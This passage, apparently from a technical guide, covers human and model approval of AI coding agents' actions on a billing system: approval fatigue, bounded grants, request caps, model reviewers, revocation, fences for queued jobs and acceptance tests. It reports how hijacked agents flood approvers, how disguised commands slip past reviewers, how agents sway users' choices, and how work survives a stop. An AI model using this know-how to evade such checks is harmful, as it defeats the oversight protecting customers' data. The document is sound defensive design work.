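The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a production database. And Anthropic published the study to support its decision to remove most prompts. Engineers protecting their own systems may well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better before a prompt could be the main protection for customers' payment records.

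If these rates are even roughly right, asking less often can stop more dangerous calls. The share of dangerous calls that people stop is the share that triggers a prompt multiplied by the share of those prompts that people refuse. If the agent asks before every call, a tired approver who refuses 5% of the prompts for dangerous calls stops 5% of those calls. If the agent asks only before the riskiest 2% of calls, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, an approver who refuses 17% of the prompts for dangerous calls stops about 15% of all dangerous calls. Even if the riskiest 2% included only a third of the dangerous calls, that approver would stop slightly more than 5%. But 15% is still far too low for a payments table, so the remaining prompts also have to be easier to judge.

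People also switch prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. These figures count what users did, so they are better evidence than survey answers, but they cover only one product.

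Evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions where a model reviewed the actions. But users chose the mode themselves, possibly based on the task, so the mode may not explain the difference.

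Attackers exploit approval fatigue in ordinary sign-ins too. In 2022, an attacker with an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, sending approval requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. A single breach doesn't show how often this works. An engineer who approves an agent's requests may be even easier to wear down, because she expects to receive them.

### Larger decisions and less review

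People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But a user may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate isn't evidence that people recognise dangerous plans.

People can also follow an agent's lead without realising it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners analysed data with an AI coding agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

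The trial's result suggests that an approver who reads the agent's argument first may no longer be an independent check, so the approval page should show the facts of the action before the agent's explanation. The result doesn't show that people will accept a dangerous action because an agent recommends it, since neither option in the trial was wrong.

Companies are meanwhile requiring less human review. JumpCloud, which sells identity management software, surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US. One of its executives reports in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* that a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The survey that Zorz reported also suggests that review is declining. Neither survey shows whether companies replaced human review with a better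 check or just removed it.

### What simulations add

In an October 2026 preprint, Kodathala and colleagues estimated how often a selective policy would interrupt people. The study had no human subjects, and its simulated approvers followed rules the researchers chose, so it can compare designs under those rules but can't show how often real people catch an attack.

In a test on 97 ordinary tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, the gateway requested approval an average of 0.75 times per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the kind of work, and every task finished. At that rate, 40 sessions would produce 30 prompts, which would take seven and a half minutes to read. This is close to the six minutes for asking about the riskiest 2%, although the benchmark's tasks may differ greatly from a real session.

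They also compared policies for when a gateway should ask a person for approval. The simulated person became more likely to approve with each prompt in a ten-task session. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees.

Of the selective policy's 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions it allowed without a prompt. Only about six points came from attacks that a prompt could have stopped, so the remaining prompts worked fairly well, but the policy exempted too many dangerous actions from prompts. The ranking of the policies also changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company can't rely on the simulation to choose a policy.

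### Bounded grants and batches

Letting a single approval cover several actions reduces the number of prompts. Suppose the billing agent finds duplicate charges one at a time and refunds each when it finds it. Thirty refunds would require 30 prompts. With a bounded grant, the engineer can approve up to 30 refunds at once, limited to $200 each and $3,000 in total. The grant expires at three o'clock, and each refund must go to the card that made the original payment. A hijacked agent could then misspend at most $3,000.

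The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built is stricter. After a person approves an action, the gateway can offer to allow similar ones on terms it sets itself. Only the amount and free text may vary, both within limits, while recipients, accounts, files and web addresses stay fixed. The grant covers one tool in one session. By default, the gateway also requires a new approval once a user's actions, excluding reads, reach five or total $200 within ten minutes. The refund grant, by contrast, lets the recipient vary, so it is safe only if the payments service checks the card each time.

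A careless approval does more harm when it creates a bounded grant. In one simulated attack, the attacker tried to reuse an approval for a different recipient. Offering grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver compared the main details, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver sometimes agreed without reading, because a single careless answer also approved the later actions. Grants save time only when work repeats. They made no difference in the comparison of prompting policies, because no AgentDojo task repeated a similar action.

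With batching, the agent collects all 30 refunds and the engineer approves the list with one signature. She sees every recipient and the total, and the agent can't add to the list afterwards. But the refunds have to wait, by half an hour on average if the agent sends a list every hour, and one bad entry is easy to miss among 29 good ones. A short wait is harmless for refunds, so a batch is the better choice. A bounded grant is more useful when each action depends on the result of the last one, because the agent can't list the actions in advance.

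### Request caps

A hijacked agent may try to get an approval by asking repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on approval requests within a run in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could measure this. In five of them, a single model response created 20 pending approvals.

Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and three per person. It merges identical requests, and it locks a requester out after three refusals. If an approver accepts each bad request with an independent probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is

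1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 20%, the agent has a 99% chance of success with 20 requests and a 49% chance with three. Results were similar in the simulations, where flooding always succeeded without limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them.

A cap on pending approval requests helps only if the approver usually refuses bad ones. Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command 86% of the time, and at that rate the first bad request would usually get through. Caps can also delay legitimate work. If an engineer is limited to three pending requests and one agent uses all three, her other sessions have to wait until she answers.

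### Approving a plan

An engineer can also approve the agent's plan before the agent changes anything. In the plan mode described in Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, which the user can correct in a text editor. Claude Code normally can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan.

Reviewing a plan gives the engineer one larger decision at a point when changing direction is easy. But reading a plan takes longer than reading a command. At two minutes each, plans for all 40 daily sessions would take 80 minutes to read, so the company should require them only for sessions that will change something important.

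A plan is also written in ordinary language, and nothing ensures that the later commands match it. "Delete the duplicate charges" describes both a correct script and one that deletes genuine payments. After the user approves a plan, Claude Code switches to another permission mode, in which either the user or a model reviews further actions. The billing company could use an approved plan to set the session's scope, but the engineer would still have to approve the migration script itself.

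### Model reviewers

A model reviewer is a second language model that judges the agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's version is auto mode. According to Anthropic, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the reviewer, and text injected into a log doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

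The review starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If this first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. In a day of 1,200 harmless calls, the second stage would reduce wrongful blocks from about 100 to about five. The agent can usually find another way to continue after a block, so few of those five would need a person to step in.

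The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what its user wanted, the reviewer's miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history. An approval tied to an exact action avoids this mistake, because software can check what the person approved without interpreting a conversation.

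The model reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers refused. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands the model allowed, so adding their review to the model's would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. An engineer who knows the system might catch more, but routine human review of everything the model allows would probably catch little.

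Model reviewers also did well in tests of prompt injection, though not every result shows how much they helped. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the reviewer, which left little room for improvement. The benefit is clearer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning on automatic review reduced its rate of successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%.

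A reviewer's decisions depend heavily on what the reviewer sees. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 language models the same requests both as the agent described them and in a display generated by trusted software. The models caught 30% of bad requests from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted display. With the trusted display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The attacks in this test were visible on the display, whereas Jing tested three models on commands disguised to look harmless, and they let nearly all of them through.

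### The current default in Claude Code

From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-data rules start in manual mode, as do scripted runs. Scripted runs have no one to ask by default, so calls that need approval fail unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them.

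In Claude Code's auto mode, most file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, and most other actions go to a model reviewer. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

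Auto mode's reviewer can add a round trip before each shell command or network request, and on some plans it uses tokens the customer pays for. In return, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but some of that difference may come from the kind of teams that chose to adopt it.

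Auto mode would block the billing migration because production migrations are on its default list of blocked actions. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action in the conversation. This is convenient for ordinary work, but the approval comes through the agent's chat, which isn't an independent channel.

Anthropic also warns that the reviewer can lose an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying" when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. It recommends a fixed deny rule where the user needs a guarantee, and still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production. The company running the migration should therefore keep it behind its own broker, where the engineer approves it with a passkey.

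### Combining the remedies

These remedies can work together because they suit different parts of the billing work.

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost | Use in the billing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded grant | One answer covers repeated actions | A careless answer exposes the whole limit | Similar low-value actions that the agent can't list in advance |
| Batching | The person sees every action and the total | Actions wait, and a long list hides mistakes | Refunds for duplicate charges |
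| Request cap | Limits repeated attempts | Delays legitimate bursts and needs an attentive approver | Every session |
| Approved plan | One early decision that people are more likely to question | Takes longer to read and doesn't bind later commands | Sessions that will change production |
| Model reviewer | Removes most prompts and doesn't tire | Misses some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones | Shell commands and network requests outside production |

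If the company can add only one of these, it should probably be a model reviewer for ordinary calls. That would remove most of the 1,200 daily prompts and, on the evidence so far, stop more dangerous commands than a tired person. The reviewer should not decide on the migration by itself. A 17% miss rate may be acceptable when an engineer can discard a bad branch, but with the same reviewer controlling the production database, too many customers would lose payment records.

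## Revoking access, handling outages and testing the system

Some dangerous actions will get past both the approvers and a model reviewer, so the company also needs a way to stop a session before its credentials expire. Suppose the engineer notices that the billing agent is collecting customers' addresses, which have nothing to do with duplicate charges. When she presses a stop button, the broker has to withdraw every permission the session holds.

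### Three ways to end access early

The most direct method is to delete the account. If the broker created the PostgreSQL account `agent_4821` for this session, it can run:

```
ALTER ROLE agent_4821 NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
  FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'agent_4821';
DROP OWNED BY agent_4821;
DROP ROLE agent_4821;
```

The first command blocks new logins. The second closes open connections, and the database undoes any transaction the agent had not finished. The last two remove the account's permissions and then the account itself. (The third would also delete any tables the account owned, but this one owns none.)

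Deleting an account revokes access almost immediately, but the log service has no account to delete. It accepts any unexpired token with a valid signature, so the agent could keep reading logs for up to 15 minutes.

The log service can instead check each token with the authorization server that issued it, using OAuth token introspection (RFC 7662). The server replies that the token is active or inactive, so a revoked token fails on its next use. But every call has to wait for this reply, and the server has to handle a check for each one. A service can reduce the load by reusing a reply for, say, 30 seconds, but a token revoked during that time still works until the 30 seconds are up.

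With the third method, the issuer notifies the services when it revokes a session. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, has approved final standards for sending such notices, called the Shared Signals Framework. One of them, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, defines a "session revoked" event and covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to an agent's session. Each event is a signed token that the sender can push to the services or the services can poll for, according to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements so that different companies' products can exchange these events.

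The event only reports the revocation, so the log service still has to match the event to the agent's token and refuse that token until it expires.

The table compares the methods for an agent that makes ten calls a second with a 15-minute token. The 30-second and two-second delays are examples.

| Method | Calls possible after revocation | Load | If the issuer is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | Up to 9,000 | None | The token works until it expires |
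| Delete the account and close its connections | Only work already under way | A few commands per session | The account stays until someone else deletes it |
| Check every call | Only work already under way | 400 checks a second for 40 simultaneous sessions | Services must refuse every call |
| Check, and reuse the answer for 30 seconds | Up to 300 | At most one check per session every 30 seconds | Calls stop within 30 seconds |
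| Broadcast that takes two seconds | About 20 | One message per service for each revocation | No notice arrives, so the token works until it expires |

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting how many times a credential can be used instead of how long it lasts. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per time step and lost its authority at the start. The agent completed 6,000 unauthorised operations when its credential expired after 60 steps, 2,400 with a check every 23 steps, 500 with a revocation broadcast that took five steps, and 50 with a credential that allowed 50 operations before renewal.

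These results follow from multiplying speed by delay, so the simulation adds little evidence. The comparison also favours the use limit, which sent the agent back to the issuer every 50 operations, while the periodic check ran only every 2,300. In a slower scenario with ten agents, all four methods allowed between 15 and 35 unauthorised operations on average. The real advantage of a use limit is that a faster agent can't exceed it. But as Parakhin concedes, an attacker can choose the most harmful operations within the limit. The service also has to count the operations itself, because a hijacked agent could ignore its own counter.

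For the billing fix, broadcasting revocations and giving access a short expiry are enough for reading logs. The company should check that access is still valid before every operation that changes payments, since there are few of these operations and even one can do lasting damage.

The broker can also revoke access routinely when a stage of the task ends. For *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor that gives a coding agent access to an extra file and withdraws it when, for example, the tests pass. The monitor refused all ten later attempts to reuse withdrawn access. A comparison system that made the same grants but never withdrew them allowed all ten, and the agent completed its tasks equally well under both. The monitor handled one request at a time. A system that handles several at once must check access again just before each change, or a call allowed before the withdrawal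 could still take effect afterwards.

### Work that continues after a stop

A stop button may report success while the agent's work continues elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains what the usual signs of a stop prove.

| What the engineer sees | What it proves | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A tool confirms the cancellation | The tool accepted the request to cancel | Work already under way or passed to another service |
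| The agent's process has ended | That one process has stopped | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and work at other services |
| The broker has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, cached decisions and queued jobs |

The standard protocols for agents do not guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it. According to *Airlock* (2026), a program that receives a cancellation under the Model Context Protocol "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, guarantees only an attempt to cancel the task.

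Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, and in all five a parallel action could run while the request was pending, so a refusal could come too late to stop it. The tests used small scripted workflows with no model, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are in ordinary use.

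Queued jobs are easy to overlook when revoking an agent's access, because they can still run after its token is revoked. Suppose the billing agent schedules a migration for 2 a.m. and the engineer stops the session and revokes the agent's token at midnight. The migration still runs because the scheduler runs jobs under its own login.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a check, which they call a fence, at every service that can make a change. Each job carries the number of the session that authorised it. When the engineer stops the session, the broker retires that number, and each service rejects any further change that depends on it, including changes queued earlier. The broker reports that the session's authority has ended only after every service has confirmed its fence and the broker has accounted for all messages in transit. If a service doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout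 cannot change it to a success.

They tested the idea with a local program that tried to make a change after its session had been stopped. The change went through in both runs that relied on a confirmed cancellation, and in the one run that only stopped new credentials from being issued. With a fence, the program refused the change in both runs. The experiment involved no outside service, so it supports the logic of the design but doesn't show that real providers can implement it.

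Sub-agents may also keep working after their parent stops. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a sub-agent's credential depends on regular signals, called heartbeats, from its parent. If the heartbeats stop, the credential expires after a known delay. A hijacked parent could keep sending heartbeats, so the broker needs a way to block them.

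Stopping every sub-agent can also be a mistake. *VERA* (2026) examines sub-agents that several parents have authorised. For example, the billing agent and another team's agent might share a test runner. Shutting it down would interrupt the other team's work, but leaving it alone could let it finish the billing work with the other team's permissions. Revocation should remove only the authority that came from the billing session. The test runner may then continue a job only if another parent has separately authorised that job.

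Revoking access doesn't erase the addresses the agent has already read, which may remain in the model's context, in temporary files or in messages to sub-agents. The company should destroy the session's container and replace any password or key the agent read. It also has to repair completed changes separately, for instance by restoring deleted payments from a backup, and it can't recall data the agent has sent outside the company.

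### When the broker or the approvers are unavailable

The more services an action depends on, the more often an outage will block it. If the broker, the sign-in server and the approval store are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available at once 99.7% of the time. That leaves about 130 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with 43 for one service.

During an outage, the system should fail closed by issuing no new credentials and running no migrations. An agent that already holds a log token can keep reading logs until the token expires. This is usually harmless, but an offline broker can't revoke the token, so the engineer needs another way to stop the agent, such as cutting its container off from the network.

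Systems don't always fail closed as intended. When Jing deliberately broke parts of a system designed to fail closed, for example by corrupting its policy file, it did so 87.5% of the time. According to the *Airlock* comparison, some errors in the check before a tool call in the agent framework CrewAI let the call go ahead.

If the approvers are unavailable, the migration usually has to wait. A night's delay may cause more double charges, but the company can refund them. The situation is different if a failed change has stopped all customers from paying, the repair needs a migration, and the broker is offline. For such cases, the company can set up emergency access in advance:

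1. Only named people can request or use it. No agent can.
2. Any two of five trained people can open it. If each is reachable 80% of the time, at least two are available 99.3% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the usual 2-of-3 quorum.
3. It works without the broker. For example, the company could use secret sharing to split an administrator's password into five shares, which their holders keep offline.
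4. Its use immediately alerts the security team, and a separate system records every command.
5. Access ends after an hour unless two people renew it. The company then changes the password, because the people who combined their shares have seen it.
6. Someone who took no part reviews the commands the next working day and compares them with the stated reason.

After an outage, adding a second copy of the broker and training more approvers would deal with the cause directly. Someone will probably suggest keeping a permanent administrator key for next time, since it might well have shortened the outage. But because such a key works without the broker, it also bypasses the broker's scopes, approvals and records every other day, and an agent may find it, as happened at PocketOS. If engineers repeatedly use emergency access for the same repair, the company should make that repair an ordinary operation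 with its own scope and approval rule.

### What the log must record

Surapani and colleagues argue that a person must be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. That requires a record that an investigator can follow from the original request to its result.

| Question | What to record for the migration |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The engineer, the ticket, the agent and any sub-agent that passed on the request |
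| What did they ask for? | The database, the full script and its hash, and the scope and expiry of the credential |
| What did the approver see? | The complete approval page, including the agent's explanation |
| Who decided? | Each person's answer, signature and time, including refusals and requests that expired |
| Which rules applied? | The policy version, the quorum and the list of eligible approvers |
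| What ran? | The hash of the script that ran, the start and end times, the result and the number of rows changed |
| How did access end? | The expiry or revocation, and when each service confirmed it |

A shared request number should link these entries. The broker should write the approval to the log before it runs the migration, and refuse to run the migration if that write fails. The log must never contain the credential. Scripts and approval pages can include customers' details, so the company has to restrict who may read the log.

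A log can look complete in testing and still lose records in use. Jing's system recorded every step when actions ran one at a time, and lost records only when several programs wrote to the log at once. A file lock ended the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged entries without warning. If the broker numbers each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, an auditor can detect gaps and alterations. The broker should also send the latest number and hash to a separate system, so that nobody can remove the end of the log unnoticed.

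### Jing's test of instructions and enforcement

Jing's study, published in September 2026, is a useful model for testing an approval system because it compares instructions with enforcement and measures how much legitimate work the controls block. In the study's system, a planner proposes an action, a policy gate uses fixed rules to allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log.

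The 313 test cases consisted of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to alter, forge or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. Jing finalized the cases before evaluating any version of the system. The main attack figures come from 117 of the disguised actions, because the other five could not have run on any version.

| Version of the system | Disguised attacks let through |
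|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of the command | 43.6% |
| Full approval system | 30.8% |
| Full system that also checks the file just before running it | 30.8% |
| The same system inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The last step is due entirely to the sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change. The file check made no difference to disguised attacks because it addresses the misuse of approvals, where it raised the share of attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making each approval single-use raised the share of replayed approvals blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

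These controls also wrongly refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The first count was 11, but five came from an error in how Jing modelled the sandbox. The other six happened because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the sandbox blocked work that the gate had allowed. A company could probably avoid many such refusals by using the same list for both.

By comparison, the three language models that Jing only told to seek approval permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions (349 of 447 usable answers). That count includes requests for confirmation, which GPT-6 Astra made in about a third of all its answers. But none of the models reliably refused dangerous actions, and an agent working alone may have nobody to ask for confirmation.

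Instructions also can't help if the agent has no chance to follow them. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a condition after the model had requested an action but before the service carried it out. The service's own check refused 28 unauthorised changes in 23 runs, and the same changes went through when the check was absent.

The 7.7% figure is uncertain because it relies on a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable test, and five of those had an effect. The resulting rate of 7.6% is close only by coincidence, because the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. One of the five deleted a file that the sandbox should have protected, three only deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one had an unclear result.

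A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 commands with and without it. Removing the sandbox allowed 45 commands that it had blocked, and blocked none that it had allowed.

Jing built both the system and the tests, and ran them on one Windows computer. The study is a preprint, and it doesn't cover agents that collude or persuade people to grant more access. Jing also used a smaller sample to test the language models than to test the full system, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to another company, but engineers there can repeat the method.

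Testing revealed four faults that design reviews had missed. One fault made the system look stricter because it refused every request of two kinds.

### Acceptance tests for the billing agent

The company should run its acceptance tests on a copy of the billing system with invented customers. Jing saw why this matters when two test commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A monitoring check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

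Testers should send most requests from the agent's container without using the model, because a cautious model might not send the requests that would reveal a missing control. They should judge each result from the database and the service logs, not from the agent's report.

Tests that depend on timing need many repetitions. If 30 attempts all pass, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If 300 attempts all pass, it is probably below 1%.

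Any result other than the one in the second column is a failure.

| What the tester does | The system passes if |
|---|---|
| Completes the billing fix with valid approvals | The new column exists, and no check blocked a necessary step |
| Reads logs with an expired token | The log service refuses |
| Uses the log token on the payments table | The database refuses |
| Changes one character of the script after approval | The broker refuses and the table is unchanged |
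| Sends one approved refund twice in a row, then two copies of another at once | The payment records show each refund only once |
| Withdraws an approval just before the migration | The migration doesn't run |
| Changes the table's structure after approval | The broker requires a new approval |
| Answers an approval request from the agent's container or chat | The request stays pending |
| Votes twice as one approver to delete a backup, then adds a vote from the engineer who started the session | The backup still exists |
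| Leaves a request unanswered | It expires, nothing runs, and the log doesn't attribute a refusal to anyone |
| Revokes a session while it reads logs at full speed | The last successful read falls within the company's limit, such as two seconds |
| Queues a migration, then revokes the session | The job doesn't run at its scheduled time |
| Revokes the billing session while it shares a sub-agent with another team | The sub-agent's billing work stops and the other team's continues |
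| Turns off the broker, the approval store and the log, one at a time | No migration runs during any of the outages |
| Requests emergency access with one approver, then with two | Only the second request succeeds, the security team gets an alert, and access ends on time |
| Has ten sessions write to the log at once | The log contains every action, with no gaps or damaged entries |
| Gives an auditor the log and the approvers' public keys | The auditor can identify who asked, what each approver saw, who approved and which script ran |
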